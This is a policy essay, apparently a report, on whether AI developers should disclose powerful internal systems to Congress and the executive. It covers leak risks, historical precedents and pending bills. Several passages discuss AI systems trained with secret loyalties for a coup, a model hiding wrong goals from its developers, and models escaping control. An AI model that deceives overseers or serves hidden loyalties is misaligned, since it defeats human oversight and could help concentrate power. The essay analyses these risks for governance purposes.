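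Davidson acknowledged that hidden loyalties also face technical obstacles. A company that trained a model to be secretly loyal would risk someone examining a stored copy five years later with better methods. The military would probably use hundreds of different AI systems, and its security staff would look for tampering because they already worry about Chinese spies. Filan suggested that fear would restrain executives too, because a chief executive whose system could deceive everyone else should worry that it was deceiving him. Davidson replied that the executive might trust the company's private tests. But he agreed that a plotter would want to spread the system faster than a cautious company would, and might therefore hesitate.

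A president could seize power more easily than a company could, because he could act openly and claim legal authority for each step. This limits the benefit of telling more officials about AI capabilities. If a president publicly demanded that military robots obey him personally, Congress would already know and would need some other way to stop him. Still, if Congress learned early what such robots could do, it would have time to write rules before the military bought them.

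The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, which introduces another interview with Davidson, gives a 10% likelihood of such a coup over the next 30 years. This is a personal judgement that nobody can check against past cases, because nobody has observed an AI-enabled coup or an attempt at one. The argument rests on reasoning about systems that don't exist yet and on analogy with ordinary coups, of which more than 200 succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Coups are very rare in robust democracies, where Davidson sees a greater danger from elected leaders who remove checks on their power one at a time, as Venezuela's did.

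### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Some people reconsidered the coup argument in 2026 because Mythos could find and exploit software flaws largely on its own. An attack on a country's power or communications during a disputed election would once have required a team of skilled people, any of whom might have refused or warned the authorities. A smaller group could attempt it with a system like Mythos.

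Disrupting a country is still much easier than controlling it. In Forethought's hacking scenario, the president takes over robots that have replaced many of the army's soldiers, but no country has such an army. Mythos makes the claims about AI's hacking ability more credible, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone could use that ability to govern.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos to companies that run important infrastructure, including Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. This was a sensible precaution, but one private company chose who could defend themselves first, without publicly agreed criteria. Under Executive Order 14409, developers can now choose such partners together with executive branch officials, but Congress has no part in the choice.

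### Fewer people to catch mistakes

A small group could also do great harm by accident. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, argued this in the project's April 2025 essay on secret AI development. If a company secretly builds AI that is at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, he expects only a few dozen people to be responsible for working out whether it can be trusted. He expects a similarly small group of company leaders and executive branch officials to read their reports and decide which warnings to dismiss.

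The small group that knows would have to judge the safety case, in which a developer explains why it believes a system is safe. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and did calculations that convinced them it would not. Kokotajlo expects arguments about AI to be equally important but to involve "fewer calculations and more speculation", because nobody has laws of cognition comparable to the laws of physics. A system that had acquired the wrong goals might also try to hide them from its developers. Outside experts could help, but the White House would hesitate to consult them because each one might leak the information.

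Even honest and competent testers can underestimate a system. James Tillman wrote in Forethought's *ForeWord* in November 2026 that some models keep improving as they use more computing power on a task, far beyond the amounts they used in training. Testers who use a modest amount may therefore miss what the model can do with a large amount. The executives could give the NSA accurate test results in April, and both sides could still underestimate the system.

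Kokotajlo thinks a company would have a reason to tell the president. If he didn't know about the project, a whistleblower might alarm him, and he could shut it down. If the executives had already asked him to help keep the technology from China, he would probably see the whistleblower as a traitor. Telling one powerful official could therefore be worse than telling nobody, because it might win over the person best able to act on a warning. The same could happen on a smaller scale at the NSA, but the briefing might instead alarm the six officials, who might then go to the White House or Congress.

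Kokotajlo used to think openness would be bad for humanity because announcing milestones would make rivals race harder, and the winner would be someone who neglected safety or used AI aggressively to gain power. He thought the best protection was for good people to win first. He now believes that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the power gained by winning would tempt even good people to abuse it. He also expects the Chinese government to discover a secret American project, as Soviet spies discovered the atomic bomb project, so secrecy would mainly keep Americans ignorant.

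His prediction about China is plausible but uncertain. The White House has accused China of copying American models on an industrial scale, which suggests that China would be interested. But copying a model that customers can use is easier than discovering one that China has never heard of. Even if spies eventually found out, a six-month delay might matter a great deal while AI was speeding up its own development.

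Kokotajlo proposes a compromise that stops short of publishing everything. The public would know what the latest systems can do and could criticise the safety case. At least 10,000 outside researchers would have monitored access to a company's internal models, but the model weights would stay secret. He estimates that this would apply 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to safety. The top of that range looks optimistic, because ten thousand researchers are only a few hundred times as many as a few dozen, and most of them would spend less time on the problem than employees do and see less of the system. Kokotajlo accepts that some bad actors would learn things sooner, and says he is not confident in his proposals.

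### The case for telling only a few

Some information is dangerous in itself. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published a hacking tool from the NSA. It exploited a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed the patch. In May attackers used the tool to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers in about 150 countries and forced English hospitals to cancel appointments. The damage would probably have been much worse if the details had come out before the patch. Weaknesses in encryption can take years to fix, and a biological weapon may have no fix at all once its recipe is public.

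Legislators could oversee how the government handles such secrets without knowing the technical details. For the Windows flaw, a committee needed to know that the NSA was keeping serious flaws in widely used software to itself, roughly how many people this exposed, and when the agency planned to tell the manufacturer. An attacker could have done very little with those facts. Limiting the details to a few officials did not protect them either, since the NSA lost control of its tool.

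Forethought makes a similar distinction between capabilities. It would share strategic advice widely and give hacking ability first to the people who secure critical systems. It would restrict weapons research but have several government bodies supervise it. If publishing information about a capability would be dangerous, Forethought would still tell legislators from all the major parties.

The risk of a leak also rises with the number of people who know, and leaks are irreversible. In June 2017 researchers at Google told Intel and other chipmakers about serious flaws in most modern processors, later named Meltdown and Spectre. More companies gradually joined the work on repairs, and the flaws stayed secret for seven months, until reporters worked them out about a week before the planned announcement. Intel had not told the US government's computer emergency team, which learned of the flaws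 when the public did. Intel later told Congress that it had informed only companies that could help protect users.

The earlier leak calculation gives a rough idea of how much a wider briefing would add to the risk. It assumed that 50 people each had a 0.2% chance of leaking in a year, for a risk of about 18% over two years. Adding the Gang of Eight at the same rate raises the risk to 21%, and adding 40 members of the intelligence committees instead raises it to 30%. If legislators were five times as likely to leak as the others, those figures would be 30% and 63%. Someone who distrusts legislators therefore has a good reason to brief eight of them rather than 40.

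People can leak only what they know. If a committee is told that the system does most of the company's research, but not how, its members can't reveal the method. Limiting the information to executive officials and company staff doesn't guarantee secrecy. Executive officials often leak, and the government rarely prosecutes them. More than two dozen people reportedly talked to Axios about unreleased AI systems.

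Emergencies give officials another reason to limit who knows. On 16 October 1962 President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He and about a dozen advisers debated the response in secret for six days, and moved from favouring air strikes to favouring a naval blockade. He told congressional leaders about two hours before he announced the blockade on television, and some of them wanted stronger action. Kennedy later said he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had had to act in the first day or so. Officials who learned that an AI system was attacking other companies' computers might also need a few days to deliberate in secret.

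Kennedy's secrecy ended within a week because he had to announce the blockade. The invented case has no such limit, so the six officials could still be keeping the secret years later. Another secret from the missile crisis lasted much longer. Kennedy had privately agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey, and the next year his Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara, told Congress there had been no deal. An emergency can justify telling legislators late, but it is a poor excuse for misleading them after it ends.

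Many legislators would also struggle to judge a technical briefing. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and the seven members who heard about the atomic bomb understood little of what Stimson's team told them. A legislator who misread a test result might demand an unnecessary ban or repeat what a company's lobbyists said. The NSA, by contrast, employs many mathematicians and programmers who could examine the system properly.

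Kokotajlo points out that presidents, like legislators, usually lack the expertise to evaluate a safety case. Presidents rely on advisers, and legislators could do the same if the terms of the briefing allowed it. Senator Rockefeller could not evaluate Stellar Wind partly because he was not allowed to consult his staff. Many of the important questions also aren't technical. A legislator with no scientific training can ask who may use the system, whether anyone outside the company has tested it and what the agency has promised in return.

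### Deep and shallow secrets

Most of these replies depend on the difference between hiding the details of a capability and hiding that the capability exists. In *Deep Secrecy*, Pozen (2010) calls a secret shallow when outsiders know that someone is withholding information from them, and deep when a small group of similarly placed officials conceals even the secret's existence. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele introduced the distinction in 1988 for disputes between private parties. For example, an employee can ask what was said at her boss's closed meeting about her only if she knows the meeting took place.

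Most government secrets fall between these extremes. Pozen determines where by asking how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they find out. The table applies his questions to the encryption discoveries that the NSA and other agencies announced in December 2026 and to the invented company's system.

| | Encryption discoveries | Automated research system |
|---|---|---|
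| How many people know | Anyone who follows the news knows that they exist; few know the mathematics | Some company staff and six officials |
| What sorts of people know the details | Developers, some officials and perhaps a few infrastructure firms | The company, and the NSA to some extent |
| How much everyone else knows | The general subject and the agencies' assessment of the threat | Nothing |
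| When everyone else finds out | 2 December 2026 | Perhaps never |

The encryption discoveries are now a fairly shallow secret, but they were much deeper before the announcement. The agencies revealed little of the mathematics, but after the announcement technology companies could call for upgrades, journalists could look into the NSA's dealings with the developers, and any congressional committee could ask for a briefing.

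The automated research system is close to being a deep secret, but OpenAI has publicly said that it wants to build such a system, so a well-informed legislator might guess that another company had succeeded. She still wouldn't know which company had built it or which agency knew. People who request government records have the same problem. Unredacted's *What is Deep Secrecy* (2010) observes that it is difficult to request information that one doesn't know exists.

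Pozen thinks governments can justify many secrets, but that deep ones are much harder to justify. The public can at least argue about a shallow secret. For example, the public knew the White House had an unpublished framework for testing AI models, so when a Semafor commentary defended the secrecy, critics could reply. The summaries of internal risks that developers send to California are also a shallow secret, since anyone who reads SB 53 knows the state receives them. *Secrecy and Separated Powers* applies the distinction to presidents who withhold information from the other branches, and argues that openness rules made through a public process should override their claims.

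Shallow secrets can still do harm. Jenny-Brooke Condon, a law professor at Seton Hall University, argues that scholars have paid too little attention to shallow secrets that conceal illegal government conduct. Officials can also refuse to explain a secret that people know they are keeping. Congressman Engel knew that the War Department was hiding something at Oak Ridge, but it took him more than a year to get inside.

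A more serious difficulty is that rivals may mainly want to know whether a capability is possible. After Hiroshima, every government knew that an atomic bomb would work. In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering, but did not publish its training method. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with similar results. DeepSeek may already have been working on such a model, but knowing that the approach worked probably helped.

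This is a reason for caution about telling the public, but a weaker reason for not telling Congress, because a confidential briefing gives rivals nothing unless it leaks. Even a leak might not help them much in the invented case. OpenAI has already named March 2028 as its target for an automated researcher, so a foreign laboratory would learn mainly that another company had built one early, while a member of an intelligence committee would learn that the NSA had known since April.

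## How could other branches be informed without telling the public everything?

A legislator could learn that the invented company's system exists, who uses it, and what the NSA has promised, without learning how the system works. The table compares five ways to give her that information.

| Arrangement | Who learns what | How soon | Risk of a leak | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-day notice to the executive and both parties' leaders in Congress | A few officials and eight legislators learn that the capability exists | The first day | Low: few people, no methods | The legislators can't judge the news or consult anyone |
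| Cleared technical staff for Congress | Specialists working for both parties see test results and question the testers | Days or weeks | Moderate: more people, who know more | A new majority closes the office, or the executive delays clearances |
| Independent evaluators inside companies | Outsiders see internal systems in use | Almost at once | Moderate: they know many details | The company pays them or limits whom they may tell |
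| Protected disclosure by employees | A regulator or legislator hears what one employee knows | Unpredictable | Depends on the employee | Nobody comes forward, or the recipient does nothing |
| Publication after a delay | Everyone gets an edited account | Months | Low if the editing is careful | Officials keep extending the delay |

### Notice on the same day

In April the NSA heard first, so its officials could ask the company to stay silent before anyone else could respond. Such a request would have had much less effect if the company had sent the same notice to the Gang of Eight at the same time. No law required the company to do this, but it was free to share its own unclassified findings.

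The government already has a fast channel, CRITIC, for urgent warnings. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests copying it for a government-run AI project. In CRITIC's first year, around 1959, the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one. In 1979 any government official could write a message, but only the NSA could transmit it, to all the recipients at once. This arrangement would be a poor way to warn Congress about something the NSA wanted to keep quiet, so a developer should send its notices itself.

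Even if they're allowed to consult their staff, eight busy legislators can't do much with a technical notice, because few congressional staff could evaluate a frontier model.

### Technical staff for Congress

Congress once had its own specialists in the Office of Technology Assessment. In 1984 the office gave the physicist Ashton Carter access to classified studies of space-based missile defence, which President Reagan was promoting. Carter then wrote an unclassified paper, which gave Congress and the public an independent conclusion without the secrets behind it. He concluded that a near-perfect defence was too unlikely to guide national policy. The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the paper, but the office had outside experts review it and kept it in print.

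Republicans closed Congress's Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, within a year of winning both chambers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes a successor with separate majority and minority staffs and some shared nonpartisan experts. Some staff would hold clearances and use secure computers to examine classified systems. They would run some tests themselves but mostly check tests run by others, and would not have to rely on an executive body such as CAISSI.

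If each party had its own staff, Congress might get two different answers to a factual question, such as whether a model can break into a bank's computers. But each party would have experts it trusted, so a new majority would have less reason to close the office.

### Evaluators inside companies

In September 2026 Amodei called for third-party evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to accepting them without waiting for its rivals. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator inside the hypothetical company might have seen the system at work in March, before the executives had decided whom to tell.

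Outside evaluators would help Congress only if they could talk to it. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic has shared privately. Under the bill, outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would report certain imminent risks to the department within 72 hours. If the danger were grave enough, the department could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. A court would then see the evidence, but the firm's summary mentions no report to Congress. The government could act only on risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping control, so it could not act on exceptional research ability alone.

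Boeing's 737 MAX shows how company employees with a duty to the public can fail to carry it out. The Federal Aviation Administration let some Boeing employees approve work on its behalf. In 2020 a House committee reported that several of them knew about a 2012 simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a fault in new flight-control software. Boeing considered such a delay potentially catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. The software later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

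Third-party evaluators would be more independent than Boeing's employees, but a company that can end their contract still has influence over them. Government auditors would not depend on a contract with the company. In September, senators were discussing whether to let the Commerce Secretary send auditors to test companies' products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Those auditors would answer to the secretary, who could keep their findings inside the executive branch.

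### Employees who speak up

Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report a breach of the law, but keeping a powerful AI system secret is usually legal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the example of Kokotajlo, who risked nearly $2 million in vested equity when he left OpenAI in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns.

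California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. It protects employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager. An engineer at the invented company who knows only that the system does most of the research probably isn't protected.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would cover all current and former employees of AI companies, and their contractors. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that they could report security weaknesses, breaches of federal AI law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. They would need only a reasonable belief that the problem existed. They could go to a member or committee of Congress, but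 they would still need a danger or violation to report, so the bill might not protect someone who told a senator only that a secret system existed.

Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies.

A 1998 law gives the six NSA officials a separate route, because it lets intelligence employees report an "urgent concern" to the congressional intelligence committees through an inspector general. In August 2019 an intelligence officer used the law to complain about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The acting Director of National Intelligence withheld the complaint on the Justice Department's advice, but the inspector general told the committees that it existed. The committees then demanded the complaint and received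 it within three weeks.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress has previously given a committee a legal right to hear technical secrets. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber and no more than five of each nine from the same party. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the bomb programme in peacetime, had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of all its activities. In 1954 Congress extended this duty to the Defense Department's atomic work. The committee also had its own cleared staff and could send bills to both chambers.

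Under this rule the commission had to volunteer information, so members did not need to guess what to ask. In the early years, however, they preferred not to hear how many bombs the country had.

In late 1960, members of the committee used their access to visit bases in Europe where allied aircraft carried American nuclear bombs. They found some of the bombs guarded by a single American soldier with a rifle. The members reported their concerns to the new Kennedy administration, and in 1962 the president ordered coded locks for nuclear weapons in Europe. Legislators had helped correct a dangerous practice without revealing it to the Soviet Union. The committee also held public hearings on radioactive fallout in 1957 and 1959.

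The committee was less good at keeping secrets. Its staff compiled a history of the hydrogen bomb and sent a secret extract to the physicist John Wheeler to check. He lost it on a train in January 1953, and the FBI never found it.

Critics said the committee became an advocate for the programme it oversaw. Its leaders pressed Truman to build the hydrogen bomb, and it later promoted nuclear power while overseeing its safety. Several influential members came from states with large atomic sites, such as New Mexico, Washington and Tennessee. Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal argued in their 1963 book *Government of the Atom* that the committee had come to share in the executive's decisions. Other legislators had little independent information to challenge it with. In 1977 Congress abolished the committee and divided its work among several other committees.

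An AI committee could attract members from states with AI companies and data centres in the same way. Limiting how long they serve would help, as would giving a second committee the same information.

### Approval by Congress, and several holders of one capability

LawAI would give Congress a vote as well as information. Congress would list "Protected Use Cases", government activities in which officials could not use AI without its specific permission. LawAI's candidates include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the United States. To get permission for a system, the president would have to describe the system, its safeguards, its test results and who would operate it. Congress could amend the proposal and approve it through an ordinary law. The ban would still apply to every other system, and officials or vendors who wilfully broke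 it could face criminal penalties.

The Senate confirms department heads but not ordinary civil servants, partly because there are too many of them. LawAI argues that if one AI system could do the work of a whole department, its design would matter as much as the choice of department head. Examining a particular system, much as senators question a nominee, would also let Congress review design choices that it couldn't write rules for in advance.

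LawAI accepts the objection that Congress is slow, divided and short of expertise, but thinks that letting the executive automate itself without closer oversight would be disastrous. Congress already examines individual weapons in defence procurement, which gives the proposal some support.

The proposal would not have revealed the April briefing. It covers only government use, so the company could keep using the system privately. It would also let agencies develop and test systems without asking Congress, and its list of candidate uses does not include spying abroad. The committees might hear of the system only when an agency wanted to use it on Americans.

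Where publication would be dangerous, Forethought proposes that developers inform many of their own employees, as well as legislators from all major parties, executive officials and expert bodies. The information would cover systems used only inside the company and how much computing power goes to each use. Independent auditors would see enough to confirm that the information was accurate and that the company had a good reason for each omission. Officials could then rely on experts to evaluate safety tests they couldn't evaluate themselves.

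Forethought, which worries about coups, would also share access to the systems. Auditors and employees would be able to use a company's strongest research system, so that executives could not use it alone to build hidden loyalties into its successors. Several parties would monitor the people who use the systems' hacking ability for defence, in case someone exploited a flaw instead of repairing it. More people could then leak or steal something, but Forethought accepts that risk because it thinks leaving access with a single party would be worse.

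### Bills in December 2026

No federal law yet requires any of these arrangements. The table gives the main proposals and their latest known status.

| Proposal | What it would require | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (House version H.R. 3460) | Protection from retaliation for people who report AI dangers | No House committee had voted on it by late November |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Incident reports to Homeland Security within 15 days; power to order a shutdown | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
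| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Published risk information, incident reports, independent verification | In the House Energy and Commerce Committee; one sponsor is rewriting it |
| SAFE AI Act | Safety frameworks, incident reports, emergency power to stop dangerous models | Outline published on 19 November; no bill text |
| Senate negotiators' proposal | Proof of reasonable precautions, government auditors | Under discussion in September; no text published then |
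| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Private draft |

Senator Chuck Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending in November. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January will have to start again. Reuters reported that Trump has suggested he would not sign new rules for AI.

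The Kill Switch Act would not have covered the invented system, because it applies only to systems offered to outsiders. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not cover the Hugging Face breach that preceded the bill. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would make companies that train frontier models submit to outside review. Representative Lori Trahan's rewrite comes closer to covering the April case, because it would add disclosure and audits where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues report that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes.

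The SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties and would let states adopt stronger rules, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office. Mackenzie Arnold, who directs LawAI's American policy work, wants a law to cover more than incidents. At an August event described by LawAI (2026), she called companies' voluntary reports insufficient and asked for mandatory incident reporting and greater visibility into internal deployment.

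Congress could create a new AI committee without Trump's signature. Senators Ruben Gallego and Ben Ray Luján asked for a Senate select committee in September. Luján said that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane" and that the panel would coordinate existing committees without replacing them (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Senator John Hickenlooper made a similar proposal in November. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from committees like his "makes no sense" (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*). The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* favours a committee of both chambers because of the danger of automated AI research.

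A new committee could hold hearings and, with its chamber's permission, issue subpoenas. But Congress would have to pass a law to give the committee the right to be informed without having to ask, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had.

### A schedule for one discovery

Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model and finds that, without human help, it can exploit previously unknown flaws to break into the controllers that run many power stations. The developer could use the following schedule, which is an illustration and not a legal requirement.

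| When | Recipient | What the developer sends | What it holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | NSA and CISA | A one-page summary and details of the flaws | Model weights |
| First day | Gang of Eight | The same summary: what the model can do, who can use it and who else knows | The flaws and attack code |
| First day | Maker of the controllers | Details of the flaws | The model's other abilities |
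| First week | Cleared technical staff from both parties, and CAISSI | Test methods and results, a supervised demonstration, and the embedded evaluators' assessment | Working attack code |
| First week | Power companies | Instructions for protecting their controllers | How to exploit the flaws |
| First month | All members of the intelligence committees | A closed briefing, including any official request for silence and any contract offer | Technical details an attacker could use |
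| First month | One state safety office | A summary of the risk and the precautions | The flaws and attack code |
| First month | The public | A statement that the model has a serious cyber capability, and a list of who has been told | Which equipment is affected |
| Half-year | The public | Test results, the date of each notice and the reason for each omission | Attack code and any unrepaired flaws |

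The first day should be the day the test produces a worrying result, even if the developer has not confirmed it. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends testing and reporting at regular intervals, after each set increase in effective computing power, and whenever a model shows a capability on a list agreed beforehand. In 2025, OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests whenever effective computing power doubled, Anthropic's whenever it grew fourfold, and Google DeepMind's whenever it grew sixfold. The threshold for reporting should be lower than the threshold for stopping work, so that officials find out while they still have time to act.

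The agencies and the eight legislators receive the same summary so that each audience keeps the developer honest with the other, as in Farrell and Gibbons's model.

The extra recipients add some risk of a leak. Suppose 60 people at the company and the agencies know from the start. Eight legislators join them on the first day, 20 technical staff after a week and 40 committee members after a month. If each person has a 0.2% chance of leaking per year, as assumed earlier, the chance of a leak before the half-year report rises from about 6% to 11%. This estimate leaves out the manufacturer, the power companies and the state office. But the legislators don't have the attack code, so the most they could reveal is that the capability exists. The public learns that after a month.

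Delayed publication is already normal for software flaws. Google's Project Zero, which looks for them, generally gives a manufacturer 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details. Power stations may need longer because their operators can't easily shut equipment down to update it. The schedule therefore allows the developer to withhold unrepaired flaws after half a year, but the developer should have to explain why to the evaluators and to leaders of both parties. Otherwise the delay could go on indefinitely. A 1992 law required the government to release its records on President Kennedy's assassination by October 2017 but allowed presidents to postpone the release, and they did so for years.

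The NSA might also prefer to keep the flaws for its own use. A policy published in 2017 sets out how agencies decide whether to tell manufacturers about flaws or exploit them. Nondisclosure agreements with private companies can exempt flaws from that process, and Executive Order 14409 provides for such agreements. This is one reason for the developer to tell the manufacturer directly.

### If the executive classifies the discovery

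The executive cannot ordinarily classify a private company's own discovery. But if the developer made the discovery under an NSA contract, or by running the order's classified benchmark, the result probably belongs to the government. A developer that wants to stay free to inform others should therefore run its own tests and send the first day's notices before it asks officials to assess the model.

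If classification comes after the first day, the Gang of Eight already know what to ask about. Classification could disrupt the later steps more easily. Members of Congress don't need clearances, but their staff do, and executive agencies carry out the background checks. Officials could also say that a staff member has no need to know. The developer might cancel its public statement, even if the classification did not legally cover it, because the company could not tell which facts were safe to publish.

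A 1976 resolution allows the full Senate to vote to release classified information over the president's objection, and the House has a similar rule. Neither chamber appears to have used this power against a president's wishes, so a developer or legislator should not rely on it.

### If one party controls every recipient

The schedule includes leaders of both parties, but a law could easily name only agency heads and committee chairs. Under such a law, a party that held the White House and both chambers would control every federal recipient. That party could ignore the notice or release only the parts that helped it.

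In January 2018 the Republican majority on the House Intelligence Committee voted to release its own memo about the surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser, but not the Democrats' reply. Both parties had seen the underlying evidence, but the reply came out about three weeks after the Republican memo, in redacted form.

Even when minority leaders receive the notice, they usually can't call a hearing or issue a subpoena. A 1928 law lets seven members of the House oversight committee, or five members of its Senate counterpart, request information from an agency without the majority's consent. The Supreme Court has not settled whether these members can sue if the agency refuses.

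The state office offers some protection. Democrats will hold 30 governorships after gaining six in November, according to Lau and colleagues, and New York's new office will be able to share what it learns with other government bodies. The evaluators could also be allowed to brief minority members directly. None of this helps much if the leaders of both parties agree to keep quiet, as the seven legislators did in 1944. The rest of Congress would then find out only from the public statement, an employee or a leak.

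## Is "hiding from the government" the right description?

Suppose a leak reveals the April briefing. A senator says the company hid its system from the government. A reporter writes that the company and some NSA officials hid it from the rest of the state. The company's lawyer says it dealt confidentially with the proper authority. All three agree on the facts but disagree about what counts as "the government" and who owed it an answer.

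### The senator's case

Congress writes the laws that would govern the system and approves the budget of the agency that heard about it. *Congressional Oversight Manual* (Wilhelm, Garvey and Davis, 2026), a guide for legislators and their staff, quotes Woodrow Wilson's 1885 view that "vigilant oversight of administration" was just as important as lawmaking. If a builder finds cracks in a school's foundations and tells only a caretaker he knows will keep quiet, the school's governors can reasonably say he hid the cracks from the school.

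The senator also can't rely on the executive branch to pass the news on, or even to keep a record of it. On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Presidential Records Act, which governs White House records, was unconstitutional and that the president need not comply with it. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the office argued in part that the Act was designed to help Congress get those records. The opinion does not bind Congress or the courts, but the executive branch customarily treats such opinions as binding. If the company had briefed the White House instead of the NSA, Congress might later find that no record of the briefing was kept.

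But Wilson's remark supports a duty to answer Congress when it asks, which is different from a duty to volunteer information. Nobody in Congress asked in April, and no federal law required the company to disclose anything unasked. The senator's wording is also inaccurate, because six government employees knew.

### The reporter's case

The reporter avoids this problem by not treating the government as a single thing. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968), the political scientist Graham Allison argued that most people explain foreign policy as if each nation were one person choosing the best way to reach a goal. He thought governments were closer to a "conglomerate of semi-feudal, loosely allied organizations".

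Allison compared this to watching a chess game on a screen that shows only the moves. A viewer at first assumes that one player is moving the pieces. After several strange games, she might suspect that separate organisations each move their own pieces by routine, or that several players with different aims bargain over every move.

Either could explain the NSA's silence. The six officials might send the hacking details to colleagues who protect networks and file the rest, because the agency has no procedure for telling a committee about a company's research ability. Or they might keep the news to themselves to gain an advantage over the Treasury or the National Cyber Director. Allison noted that the Air Force objected to President Kennedy's first budget, which gave it about 4% more money but a smaller share of defence spending. Officials might similarly value knowing something before other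 agencies do. "Hid" is a fair description if the officials wanted an advantage, but not if they merely filed a report.

Allison offered his claims about organisations only as tendencies. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, found that the 1999 edition of Allison's later book did not explain the crisis and left some of the theory's conceptual problems unresolved. The theory is still a useful warning against inferring a government policy of secrecy from the silence of six people.

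Congress is also many people rather than one. In a 1992 article, *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"*, the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle criticised judges for looking for the intention behind a law. In a passage quoted by Econlib, he called "legislative intent" a contradiction in terms, like "jumbo shrimp". Legislators may vote for the same bill for opposite reasons, and majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. In this invented example, each group is a third of the legislature.

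| Group | Likes most | Likes next | Likes least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety campaigners | Ban the system | License it | Do nothing |
| Moderates | License it | Do nothing | Ban the system |
| Opponents of regulators | Do nothing | Ban the system | License it |

Two thirds of the legislators prefer a ban to a licence, two thirds prefer a licence to doing nothing, and two thirds prefer doing nothing to a ban. The result depends on the order of the votes, which the leaders largely control. A company that has briefed one of those leaders can't claim that Congress approves of its silence.

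In *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?* (2017), the law professor Ryan Doerfler replied that the Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws as a single body, so Congress is an "it" in law. He also thought Shepsle was wrong to assume that a group can intend something only if its members' views can be combined into one. If a company's chief lawyer decides to settle a lawsuit, the company intends to settle, even if most of its managers have never heard of the case, because they have agreed to leave legal strategy to her. Doerfler still concluded that Congress rarely has intentions, because its members have not agreed to let a bill's sponsors speak for them.

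The Congressional Research Service's *Site Visits, Information Gathering, and Oversight by Members of Congress* (2025) explains, however, that both chambers have delegated the power to investigate to their committees rather than to individual members. By Doerfler's reasoning, a company that formally briefs an intelligence committee comes closer to telling Congress than one that privately tells fifty members. The seven legislators who heard about the atomic bomb in 1944 had no such mandate from their colleagues.

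Congress may be able to intend things more easily than it can know them. In *Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy*, Victoria Nourse argues that groups like Congress act and make decisions, and that people can find out what those decisions mean. In *For all intents and purposes*, Wright (2006) agrees that Congress has intentions when it passes a law, but advises caution about attributing other mental states to it. Congress can adopt a statute by voting, but it has no comparable procedure for learning a fact. The claim that "Congress knew" therefore leaves open which members knew and whether they could do anything about it.

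### The lawyer's case

The company's lawyer could begin with *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), in which the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 on 29 June that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. The majority quoted James Madison's argument that officials at every level should depend on the president, and the president "on the community". On this view, the six officials answer to the president through their superiors, and he answers to the voters. The Court also cited Alexander Hamilton's view that a single president could act with more "secrecy, and dispatch" than an executive of several people.

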